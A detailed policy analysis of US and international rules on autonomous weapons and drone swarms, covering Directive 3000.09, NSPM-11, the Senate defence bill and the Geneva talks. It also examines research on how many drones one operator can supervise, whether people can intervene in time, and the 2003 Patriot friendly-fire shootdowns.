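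The third case is a swarm that divides targets among its members. Its classification depends on where the list of targets came from. If an operator marks a formation of six tanks on a recent image and the drones run an auction to assign the tanks among themselves, the swarm is semi-autonomous, because the operator selected the group and software only divides it up. If the operator orders the swarm to destroy tracked military vehicles anywhere in the farmland block, the swarm is autonomous, because the operator described a type of target without selecting any.

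This distinction is sensible, but it can be hard to apply in a moving battle. The six tanks may split up, and two others may join the column. A drone that arrives ten minutes later detects eight tanks and may be unable to tell which six the operator chose. The directive also sets no maximum size for a target group. Six tanks in one field are clearly a formation, and an armoured brigade spread across a district might be one too, even if the operator who selects it does not know where most of its vehicles are.

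The directive does not cover unarmed aircraft, and some of the twenty drones are unarmed scouts. But if a scout's image-recognition program classifies a shape as a tank and an armed drone attacks it as a result, the scout has performed an important part of the weapon's function. A review of only the armed drones would miss the software most likely to cause a mistake.

### Semi-autonomous by doctrine alone

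The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one "intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected, so the exemption depends on how the armed forces intend to use the weapon. Critics complain that this allows a weapon able to select its own targets to enter service as semi-autonomous simply because the armed forces promise to use it that way.

The clearest example in the definition is a missile that finds its target after launch. Once its seeker switches on, the missile homes in on what it detects, whether or not an operator chose that object. It counts as semi-autonomous if crews follow tactics that make it likely that the only targets in the seeker's view are the ones they selected. If the same missile were fired into an area where nobody knew what was there, it would select its own target.

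A CCA's classification could come to depend on doctrine in the same way. Suppose its mission software can detect an aircraft, classify it as hostile, move into position and fire, but holds fire until the pilot presses a button. The button might be the only difference between the two categories. An army or air force that plans always to use the button can classify the CCA as semi-autonomous, and then no senior official has to ask how well the software selects targets without the pilot's approval.

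There is good reason to consider intention, because a test based only on what a weapon could do would cover many homing missiles that have been in service for decades. It would overload three senior officials with reviews of weapons that crews use safely.

The directive also has some safeguards against abuse. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs a senior review. Program officials must document any decision that a weapon is exempt, and commanders may not use or modify a weapon outside its exemption without approval. So doctrine alone can get a capable weapon into service, but a commander can't lawfully switch to autonomous use just by rewriting the doctrine.

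These protections would be weakest when they matter most, in a war where jamming keeps pilots from pressing the button. Commanders would have thousands of aircraft that could fight without it, and the deputy secretary could waive the reviews. The aircraft might never have been tested in that mode. A better rule would require the senior reviews whenever only a software setting or an operator's habit keeps a weapon semi-autonomous.

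*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the definitions because the Pentagon's push to put AI in weapons has exposed a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. The president had by then ordered an update to the whole directive, but for a different reason.

### The order to rewrite the directive

The American rules began to change in April 2026, when the military revised its targeting doctrine. This doctrine guides staffs in choosing and approving targets but doesn't authorise weapons. A change in doctrine can still affect how the directive applies, because a weapon's category depends partly on how people intend to use it.

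On 5 June, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) to speed up the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*. The memorandum also revoked some Biden administration restrictions, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* explains.

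The memorandum does call for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", but this partly means government control over suppliers. Contracts must ensure that no company can block, disable or materially modify an AI system that the government relies on, and agencies are to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. This would make it harder for a CCA's software supplier to impose its own limits on autonomous attacks, so any limits would have to come from the government.

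Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected in a letter to Hegseth on 12 June. He feared that a rushed update would shorten testing or make it harder for commanders to exercise judgment, leading to attacks on friendly troops and civilians.

Gallego's most interesting argument is that a country whose citizens had died in an accident with an autonomous weapon might withdraw the airfields and overflight permission that American forces depend on. An enemy would then have a reason to cause such an accident by manipulating a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly. This is a serious worry for CCA, which may operate from allied bases and depend on software that an enemy would try to deceive. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had studied the risk and whether it had told allies about autonomous weapons on or crossing their territory.

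He asked for answers by 26 June. He had not heard back in the week after he sent the letter, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A defence official gave NOTUS a general reassurance that, under Directive 3000.09, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. It sets out how the Pentagon can approve weapons that attack with no operator in the loop. The official may have meant that a person always activates the weapon and is responsible for its use, which is a much weaker promise.

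Horowitz was less worried than Gallego. He told NOTUS that his team had written the 2023 version to cope with new technology, and that he trusted the military to care about reliability. Commanders have reason to avoid weapons that might attack their own side, but this incentive does less to protect foreign civilians. It also doesn't resolve Gallego's concern about the deadline, because people who want reliable weapons can still underestimate how much testing they need. Horowitz did think Congress should write into law the human role in decisions about force.

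The 90 days ran out on 3 September. No update to the 2023 directive appears to have become public by early December. The Pentagon could have missed the deadline or issued a revision without announcing it. Vincent reported that the 30 November memo on the Autonomous Warfare Command set a 4 December deadline for sending instructions to the armed forces, but her account mentions no new version of the directive. Gallego's objections are therefore still about what an update might do, because nobody outside the government can yet compare it with the 2023 text.

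### The Senate's defence bill

Congress could make some of these rules harder to change. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee added a section on autonomous weapons to its version of the annual defence policy bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the text urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

The bill would write the directive's reviews into law, so a defense secretary could no longer abolish them by issuing a new directive. It would repeat the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and add that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over force. It would also ban the use of AI and autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

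NOTUS criticised the bill for not explaining what human judgment would look like. That is fair if it means that the bill sets no minimum, such as approval of each attack or a certain number of seconds to intervene. But the Arms Control Association lists several features that a system would need:

- supervision by human operators;
- a way to intervene or end an engagement;
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control;
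- enough monitoring data for the people in charge;
- records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets.

The requirement for supervision could be the biggest change for swarms. The directive leaves room for a swarm that nobody supervises after launch, whereas the committee's text seems to rule it out. Much would depend on how the Pentagon interpreted that text. A swarm might have a supervisor, a stop button and manual controls during its review, but lose all three when an enemy jams its radio. The list of required features leaves unclear whether the drones must then hold their fire.

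The records would be useful even without a better definition of judgment. If two drones hit the same tank, or a swarm attacks a tractor, investigators would need to know what each drone detected and how the group chose its target. The bill would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. A near miss can reveal a fault in shared software before the fault kills anyone. The Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds, would be responsible for checking that the weapons work in realistic conditions.

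The bill had not become law by late November. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the committee approved its version by 18 votes to 9, but a motion to begin debate in the full Senate failed on 14 July when it won 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 needed. The House passed its own bill by 216 to 212 on 22 July. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported after Thanksgiving that staff from the two armed services committees were still negotiating a compromise.

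Both bills expire if Congress doesn't pass a final version before 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Senator Jack Reed is in line to lead the Senate committee. The section on autonomous weapons is based largely on a bill that he and Senator Chris Coons introduced, so similar rules may well return if this attempt fails.

The Senate bill would also authorise a robotic and autonomous systems command much like the one Hegseth has proposed, with its own budget line and the authority to run operational tests. The command would both use autonomous weapons and do some of their testing, which would give it a reason to want good results. Sources disagree about whether Congress has to act. Vincent reported that a new combatant command needs authorisation in law, but according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*,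 the president can create one under existing law and then notify Congress. On that reading, legislation may be needed only for the special budget and purchasing powers.

### Britain, NATO, Australia and China

The British government's 2022 policy paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising the weapon live or setting its operating limits beforehand. The policy would therefore allow some swarms to attack without a person approving each attack, much as American policy does. It rejects weapons that would operate without meaningful human involvement throughout their life, from design to use. Reports in 2026 described a review of British policy, so this wording may change.

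NATO has no common rule that requires a human in the loop. In 2021, the alliance adopted six principles for military AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and the reduction of bias. These closely resemble the Pentagon's principles and include clear human responsibility and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, but each member decides which weapons to field. If a German CCA and an American one flew on the same mission, the pilots controlling them could have different authority to let software choose a target.

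In a 2019 paper for the UN talks, Australia described its approach as a "system of control". Control builds up through design, testing, legal review, training, rules of engagement and the orders for a particular mission. This fits how armed forces work, but a government can point to many controls without showing that any one of them would stop a particular bad attack.

China's wording sounds stricter. In a 2022 paper for the same talks, it proposed a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described by five characteristics: they are lethal, they carry out their whole task without human intervention, nobody can terminate them once started, they kill indiscriminately, and they can learn in ways that exceed human expectations.

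If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable, hardly any weapon would qualify. The farmland swarm with a countdown would fall outside the ban because an operator can stop it, and a swarm with no link might fall outside it because it attacks only tanks. But China also wrote that acceptable weapons must always remain under human control and that people must be able to suspend them at any time. Taken literally, that would require a swarm to stop when it loses its link, which goes further than the American directive. China has published too little about its own systems for outsiders to tell whether they comply with either part of the policy.

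### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers and incendiary bombs. The convention's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with a mandate for two more years of work. The mandate does not specify whether the result will be a binding treaty, a political declaration or something else.

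That falls well short of what treaty supporters had hoped for. In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called on states to agree binding rules by 2026. Austria and Mexico have been among the governments pressing for a treaty. Supporters argue that a machine should not decide to kill a person, that no one might be held responsible for its mistakes, and that states will field weapons faster than they can agree on limits. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users can't sufficiently predict, and to restrict the rest.

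The year's events in Washington strengthen their case, because a president can change national policy by order, and a partner or an enemy may not see the new version.

Russia has most consistently resisted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. It argues that existing law already covers these weapons and that there is no agreed definition on which to base a treaty. India has called a binding agreement premature. The United States has also preferred existing law and voluntary commitments, arguing that autonomy can reduce harm to civilians by making attacks more precise. These governments also don't want to give up a military capability that a rival may keep.

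The objection about rivals is hard to dismiss, because a treaty without the United States, Russia and China would leave out the countries with some of the largest programmes. But the convention works by consensus, so one state can block an agreement that nearly every other state wants. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold further consultations in New York, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia against. The General Assembly can start negotiations by majority vote, but it can't make a state join the resulting treaty.

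The Geneva group has produced a draft. Versions from 2025 would prohibit weapons that can't comply with the law of war and regulate the others. They use the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines "judgement", the word the United States prefers, with "control", which it has tried to avoid. The ways they list to achieve this include limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation.

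These are nearly the same as the farmland mission's engagement limits. If states adopted that wording, a commander could satisfy part of it before launch, without approving any individual attack. The phrase "context-appropriate" gives no figure for the size of the search area or the length of the search. A government could claim that six hours over a hundred square kilometres was appropriate, and another state would have little in the text to prove it wrong.

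## How many aircraft can one person supervise?

In American field trials, one person has directed more than a hundred robots. In a 2026 cockpit simulator, aircrew who had to check one target every 90 seconds while flying got about half of them wrong at first. These results are compatible because the tasks differ. A person can send a swarm across a river with one order, however many drones it has, but must look at each target before approving attacks, so that work grows with the number of targets.

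### The fan-out estimate

Researchers call the number of vehicles that one person can manage "fan-out". A common estimate is:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can run on its own before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time is how long the operator takes to correct it. If an operator can leave each drone alone for 60 seconds and each intervention takes 10 seconds, the estimate is that one operator can supervise 60 ÷ 10 + 1 = 7 drones. After attending to the first drone, the operator spends 10 seconds on each of the other six and returns to the first as its 60 seconds run out.

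Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* reaches the same result from the share of the operator's attention each robot takes. In this example, a drone needs 10 of every 70 seconds, or one-seventh of the operator's time, so seven drones use all of it. The paper also notes that a designer can lengthen neglect time just by slowing a robot down. A slower robot takes longer to run into problems, but it also takes longer to do its job.

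The estimate assumes a drone never has to wait. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) adds waiting time to the interaction time. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. With five seconds of waiting, the example becomes 60 ÷ (10 + 5) + 1 = 5 drones.

Even this version gives only an upper limit, as Cummings and Mitchell say. It is also hard to use for planning because each extra drone makes the others wait longer, so an engineer can't measure waiting time with one drone and then calculate how many more to add.

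### Experiments on directing separate vehicles

Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* (2004) tested how many simulated robots one person could keep moving in a maze. Eight people at a time competed for cash prizes, each with 18 robots to find ten targets. The simplest robots drove straight ahead until they hit an obstacle, and people kept an average of 1.5 of them moving. Robots that could plan a path around nearby obstacles raised the average to 5.1. In a maze with fewer obstacles, it rose to 9.1.

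Higher speed had the opposite effect. When Olsen and Wood tripled the speed of the simplest robots, fan-out fell from 2.5 to 0.9, so people couldn't keep even one robot moving all the time. Results from slow drones may therefore not apply to jets, although a CCA's software handles far more by itself than those robots did.

They first tried to measure neglect time by putting a robot in a random place, giving it a goal and timing how long it ran before it got stuck. The figures were much too high because real users stepped in earlier. Some saw a dead end coming, and others didn't trust the robot to sort out small problems. A manufacturer that measured neglect time without people would probably overestimate it too.

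Cummings and Mitchell's own experiment was closer to a military task. Twelve people, most of them officers or officer cadets, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Each person used one of four planning displays, which differed in their level of automation, in two half-hour sessions. One session had seven events that required a change of plan and the other had thirteen.

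Most of the waiting came from problems the operator had not noticed. These delays averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for drones in a queue. Adding the delays to the formula cut the estimated capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the display.

The smallest cut came with the most automated version, which armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Operators struggled most with the display that suggested ways to spread out their work. They kept trying to perfect the schedule and lost track of the drones. But only three people used each display, so the differences between displays are weak evidence.

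In a larger simulator experiment, 42 U.S. Navy personnel redirected missiles in flight to urgent targets while doing other tasks. Each person handled 8, 12 or 16 missiles. With 16, they performed significantly worse on three measures and had a poorer grasp of the situation. The experiment also supported a rule of thumb that performance drops sharply once people are busy more than 70% of the time. By that rule, the theoretical maximum of seven drones in the first example is too many, because the operator would be busy all the time.

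All three experiments measured how well people could direct vehicles. The last two involved weapons, but neither tested whether people could recognise a wrong target. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, for instance, planners had assigned the initial targets before launch.

### Why the formula fails for swarms

Fan-out assumes that the operator deals with one vehicle at a time, but in a swarm, an order can go to the whole group. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes a touchscreen interface on which the user gestures to show where the robots should gather. Software turns the gestures into a map of how densely robots should cover each area and sends it to every robot. The robots then spread out to match the map. The gestures take no longer for a hundred robots than for ten.

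Suppose an order takes ten seconds and the group then needs no attention for a minute. If the group has 100 drones, the order takes a tenth of a second per drone, and the formula gives a capacity of 60 ÷ 0.1 + 1 = 601. With 1,000 drones, it gives 6,001. The estimate rises with the number of drones, so it doesn't measure the operator's limit.

A swarm's performance may improve for a while after the operator looks away, because its members need time to carry out the last order and settle into a stable pattern. A new order during that time can reduce performance. Researchers call the benefit of waiting "neglect benevolence". It conflicts with Olsen and Goodrich's model, in which a neglected vehicle's performance falls steadily. The evidence for neglect benevolence comes mainly from mathematical models and simulated swarms.

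Suppose twenty drones are gathering at a meeting point before crossing a river. After 30 seconds, twelve have arrived and are close enough to pass messages to one another. The operator sees a group that looks ready and orders it north. The twelve leave, and the other eight arrive too late, out of radio contact. If the operator had waited another 30 seconds, all twenty would have received the order.

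The best moment to give a swarm an order can be hard to see on a map. Neglect benevolence, however, is a finding about coordinating movement, and waiting for a swarm to settle won't help if it is about to attack a school bus. Designers should keep the order to stop attacking separate from orders to move, so that an operator can stop an attack at once without disrupting the formation.

### One commander and a hundred robots

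The best-known evidence on large swarms comes from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. Its teams took mixed groups of drones and ground robots to mock towns on military training sites. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, used these exercises to test whether supervising a swarm would overwhelm one person.

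The swarm commander picked a play and could make small changes to it, according to Oregon State University, where Adams works. Each exercise lasted several days and used more vehicles than the one before, with more than a hundred in the last. Every ten minutes, the commanders reported their workload and how stressed or tired they felt. The researchers also estimated workload during the final exercise.

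The commanders' estimated workload often exceeded the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, Adams said in Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*. They still completed their missions, often in difficult temperatures and wind. According to ZME Science, overload tended to come from having to devise a new tactic or reconsider who was doing what, rather than from the number of robots.

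This is good evidence that one trained person can direct a swarm of that size, and it challenges older research. Adams told IEEE Spectrum that earlier experiments, including some of her own, had found that workload rose and performance often fell as people controlled more ground robots. She pointed out that drones meet fewer obstacles than ground robots, which have to deal with kerbs and other barriers.

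The trials in which one person supervised a swarm also relied on other staff. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes an OFFSET team that divided its people into five roles. A commander set objectives and changed the plan, and a separate operator turned the plan into orders for the swarm. Others monitored the health of the robots, managed field operations and provided support on site. An army that planned for one soldier per hundred drones would leave out much of the labour the trials required.

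The published results cover workload and completed missions, so they are evidence of how well one person can direct robots' movements. They don't show that a commander could judge a hundred attacks, or even ten. A few minutes of overload may do no harm while a swarm searches buildings, because the robots can keep searching. But if the same swarm were proposing targets and would attack each one after 30 seconds unless the commander stopped it, several attacks could go ahead before the commander caught up.

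### The review queue

Approving attacks doesn't scale in the same way. Suppose 30 armed drones each propose one target every five minutes, and the operator takes ten seconds to review each proposal. Thirty reviews take 300 seconds, the full five minutes, so the operator has no time left to plan, talk to a commander or take a second look at an unclear image.

Even that result requires the proposals to arrive at perfectly even intervals. If they arrive at random, some will come close together and form a queue. Meanwhile, any seconds with no proposal to review are lost, and an operator with no spare time never makes them up. For random arrivals and reviews of a fixed length, a standard formula gives the average wait:

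average wait = busy share × review time ÷ (2 × (1 − busy share))

With a ten-second review, the results are:

| Armed drones | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait before a review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 5 seconds |
| 21 | 70% | 12 seconds |
| 27 | 90% | 45 seconds |
| 29 | 97% | 2 minutes 25 seconds |
| 30 | 100% | keeps growing |

Adding six drones to a swarm of 21 almost quadruples the wait. In experiments with people, busier operators also left vehicles waiting longer (Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, 2010, *Modeling Workload Impact*).

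Real targets are likely to cluster more than random ones, because military vehicles often travel in groups. If the farmland swarm finds all six tanks at the same moment, the operator won't start reviewing the last picture until 50 seconds later. A vehicle moving at 30 km/h covers more than 400 metres in that time. Unless the drone keeps sending a live view, the operator may approve an attack based on a picture of a place the tank has since left.

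The ten-second review time is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. If the operator takes 20 seconds per review to check for people nearby, 15 drones are enough to take up all of the operator's time. An operator under pressure can shorten the queue by looking less carefully, so a fast-moving queue doesn't prove that anyone is judging the targets properly. Adding a second operator helps, but the number of operators has to grow with the number of proposals, which removes much of the reason for having a swarm.

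### Judging targets from a cockpit

*Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters* (Hurault, Jarry and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest recent evidence on judging targets, from a French simulator experiment. Forty military aircrew members wore virtual-reality headsets and flew a simulated aircraft at low altitude for 15 minutes. Every 90 seconds, a display showed a target that a drone had supposedly proposed, with a sentence describing the target's position relative to a reference object. The crew member had ten seconds to say whether the sentence was correct.

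In the first flight, the two groups got 48% and 51% of the answers wrong. Half of the sentences were true, so guessing would have done about as well. One group then practised the task on an ordinary computer for 45 minutes, with feedback after each answer. In a second flight a day later, the trained group got 25% of the answers wrong, while the untrained group still got 43% wrong. The trained group also answered faster, averaging 6.0 seconds compared with 7.1 for the untrained group.

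The training worked, but one error in four would be alarming if each answer led to a missile launch. The participants were young, with an average age of about 24. More practice might have reduced their errors further, but they only had to check a position. Deciding whether a vehicle was hostile or whether civilians were close to it would probably take longer.

The fan-out formula would not have predicted this problem. A task that takes 7.5 seconds and comes up every 90 seconds leaves 82.5 seconds of neglect time, so the estimated capacity is 82.5 ÷ 7.5 + 1 = 12 drones. The aircrew had the equivalent of one drone, and their accuracy was close to chance. They were also flying at low altitude, which the formula doesn't account for. A more basic flaw is that the formula includes how long answers take but not how many are right.

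The participants' ratings of their own workload were also a poor guide to their accuracy. The ratings fell by a similar amount in both groups, but only the trained group became much more accurate. We therefore can't use the OFFSET commanders' reports of how busy they felt to infer how well they would have judged targets.

### The flights at Eglin

Flight tests have so far involved small numbers of CCA-like aircraft. At Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, an F-15E and an F-16 flew with two XQ-58s, uncrewed jets that the test team uses as stand-ins for CCA. Aerospace America (2026) reports that they practised air combat beyond visual range, two against two, with simulated or real opponents. The main aim was to find out how much work a pilot had to do to manage autonomous aircraft as well as their own, and how well the pilot could keep track of events.

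The public account gives no workload scores or error rates. The main result it reports is a set of cockpit recommendations, including how to display the autonomous aircraft's planned actions. Besides directing the aircraft, the crews had to decide whether to let the software take each simulated shot, but the account doesn't report how accurate those decisions were.

There was also one crewed aircraft for every uncrewed one. The F-15E seats two, so there may have been more people in the air than drones. The F-22 pilot who directed a CCA in October 2026 also had only one to manage. These tests don't show whether a fighter pilot could handle four or six.

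Lt. Col. Matthew Borger, who works on CCA at Air Combat Command, said that orders based on a pilot's intent let one operator manage several aircraft. On the Air & Space Forces Association panel, Jensen said the mental burden of managing other aircraft in a formation was "quite high", but he expected it to fall as the software improved.

That is plausible for flying, because better software can hold a position or avoid a collision without help, as the smarter robots did in Olsen and Wood's maze. But the pilot may still need as much time to judge whether an unknown aircraft is hostile. If better software lets each pilot command more aircraft, those aircraft may also find more targets for the pilot to judge.

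Handing a CCA from one pilot to another during a mission can reduce the burden. But the new pilot has to learn what the aircraft is doing and why, which Olsen and Wood count as part of interaction time. In an air battle, the pilot may have to do this at the worst moment. One computer model of a pilot working with several drones predicted that workload would peak during heavy communication. According to the same study, combat could delay or disrupt those messages.

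### Control interfaces

Designers are trying to make orders easier to give. Jensen said his unit wanted the CCA tablet to be as easy to use as a smartphone, which people learn without a manual. *HADRON* (Casado Fauli, Malizia and colleagues, 2024), from Belgium, describes plans for a tablet for commanders and voice control for soldiers on foot, who need their hands free. It also describes plans for gloves that sense hand movements and an augmented-reality display that could switch between the operator's view and the drone's. The paper doesn't report test results.

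These controls could be useful, but they may not greatly increase the number of drones one person can supervise. Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into choosing which robot needs attention, remembering what it was doing, working out a solution and entering the command. In their experience, entering the command was a minor part of the work with several robots. A voice command saves little time if the operator still has to understand the situation before speaking.

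Interfaces that direct the operator's attention could help more. In one experiment, software tracked where people were looking and predicted when they would fail to keep a drone out of danger. Warnings at those moments halved the damage to the drones. Such warnings address the main cause of delay in Cummings and Mitchell's study, which was that operators hadn't noticed problems. But the eye-tracking experiment, too, tested moving drones, and a warning that a target needs review doesn't help the operator judge the target.

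Casado Fauli and colleagues also want software to sort people and vehicles into friendly, enemy and unknown, so that the operator can concentrate on possible threats. That would shorten the queue, but anything wrongly labelled friendly would get less attention. The labels might also encourage operators to accept "enemy" without checking, a form of automation bias.

A more ambitious idea is to let software take over tasks when the operator is overloaded. Longo warns that this can become an organisation's normal way of working. That may be fine for navigation, but if the tasks include approving attacks, people would have less control just when the most targets appeared. A safer design would let software take over the flying and make the armed drones hold their fire until the operator had caught up.

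## Can a person intervene in time?

To stop a wrong attack, a person has to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and send an order, and the order then has to take effect before the weapon hits. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on avoiding mid-air collisions puts times on a similar sequence, for a pilot with another aircraft in view:

| Step | In the cockpit | Time |
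|---|---|---|
| Notice | See an object and recognise an aircraft | 1.1 seconds |
| Understand | Realise that it is on a collision course | 5.0 seconds |
| Decide | Choose which way to turn | 4.0 seconds |
| Send | Move the controls | 0.4 seconds |
| Take effect | The aircraft responds | 2.0 seconds |

The total is 12.5 seconds, most of it spent thinking. Judging an attack will often take longer than in this example, where the pilot has only one question to answer and needs nobody's permission. In the French simulator experiment, trained aircrew took six seconds just to check a sentence about a target's position. Noticing can also take far more than a second. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, when the operator missed a drone's problem, the drone waited more than four minutes on average.

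### Fifty seconds for everything

Suppose a CCA flying beside an F-22 detects an unknown aircraft 30 km away, closing at 600 metres a second. It will reach the CCA in 50 seconds, but the pilot has much less time than that to approve a shot.

If the pilot wants to hit the intruder before it comes within 10 km, the missile must reach it within 33 seconds of detection. A missile that pulls away from the CCA at an average of 1,000 metres a second takes 10 seconds to cover that distance, which leaves 23. If software takes five seconds to establish a track, the pilot has 18 seconds left.

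According to the collision guidance, the steps from noticing to sending take 10.5 seconds. A person can therefore give approval for one intruder, but may not have time to ask a controller about friendly aircraft nearby. If two intruders needed separate decisions, the person would have nine seconds for each, which is too short.

Detecting the intruder at 60 km would give the pilot 68 seconds instead of 18. Training is unlikely to add nearly as much time. Devitt argues that practice can speed up habitual responses to some extent, but not slow, deliberate reasoning.

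### A stop order in a swarm

An order to a swarm may have to pass from drone to drone. Suppose the farthest member of a 40-drone network is six hops from the operator. Each attempt to pass the order on takes half a second and succeeds 70% of the time, and a drone that fails tries again. The average number of attempts per hop is 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.43, so the average delay is:

6 hops × 1.43 attempts × 0.5 seconds = 4.3 seconds

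A drone flying at 30 metres a second covers some 130 metres in that time. About one order in 25 takes more than six seconds, or 180 metres of flight. If jamming cuts the success rate to 30%, the average delay rises to 10 seconds, or 300 metres. The actual delay may be longer, because the calculation treats each attempt as independent, and a jammer can block a link for minutes. Sending the order by several routes helps if some of them are outside the jammer's reach.

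The operator adds 10.5 seconds to the average network delay, and the drone flies about 440 metres in that combined time. A faster radio would remove only the network delay, which is the smaller part. Confirmation that the order arrived takes another 4.3 seconds on average, and by then a drone that was already diving at its target may have hit it.

Designers can give the drones a permission to attack that expires unless renewed, rather than one that lasts until the operator cancels it. The operator's station could issue a new permission every two seconds, each valid for ten. If the operator withdraws permission or a jammer blocks the renewals, no drone starts a new attack more than ten seconds after the last permission. However, the enemy can then halt the attack by jamming.

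A person may also fail to give a stop order in time. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), drawing on the Navy's investigation, recounts how the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18s returning to their aircraft carrier in December 2024. The first crew ejected before a missile destroyed their jet, and a second missile narrowly missed the other jet. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but the battle watch captain didn't order a cease-fire for almost five minutes after the first report.

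The ship's crew had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The ship's system for identifying friendly aircraft was faulty, and people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The human delay was about 70 times the radio delay in the swarm example.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, killing three people. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that in semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley is an engineering psychologist who led the Army's later work on keeping Patriot operators vigilant. He traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge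 of space, where mistaken identity was less likely than in Patriot's crowded airspace.

The first victim was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. An American Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Patriot display shows the computer's classifications as icons, according to MIT Technology Review, and the crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and it appeared to be coming straight at them. They got no reply to a coded challenge called IFF (identification friend or foe), so they fired in self-defence.

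The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

The British inquiry found several other causes. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, so they were much broader than the threat from Iraq required. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which left the crew with a poor picture of the airspace. The battery also lacked the codes for an IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew didn't know about, probably a power failure. US Central Command found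 no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

Commanders then tried to add a human check. Hawley writes that they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April, a Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala for an Iraqi missile and reported it to its command centre, which also recorded a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading towards the battery. The matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident", according to Central Command's summary, quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The reports came from the same type of system, so they were weaker confirmation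 than they seemed.

According to Hawley, radar interference had created a false missile track. The officer directing the engagement ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile, homed in on the F/A-18 instead and killed its pilot, Lt. Nathan White.

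According to Central Command's summary, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The two accounts may describe the same order, but they differ on whether the officer meant to fire. If Hawley is right, the new safeguard failed because a single action both prepared the weapon and approved the attack. Hawley also reports that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, while Central Command said that no disciplinary action was warranted.

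The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not this war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. With so many friendly flights, even a tiny error rate will cause the system to mistake some aircraft for missiles. Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among eleven engagements, so nearly one in five engagements was a mistake, even though the system misidentified very few of the aircraft it tracked. The board also judged that Patriot successfully intercepted eight of the nine enemy missiles, and probably the ninth.

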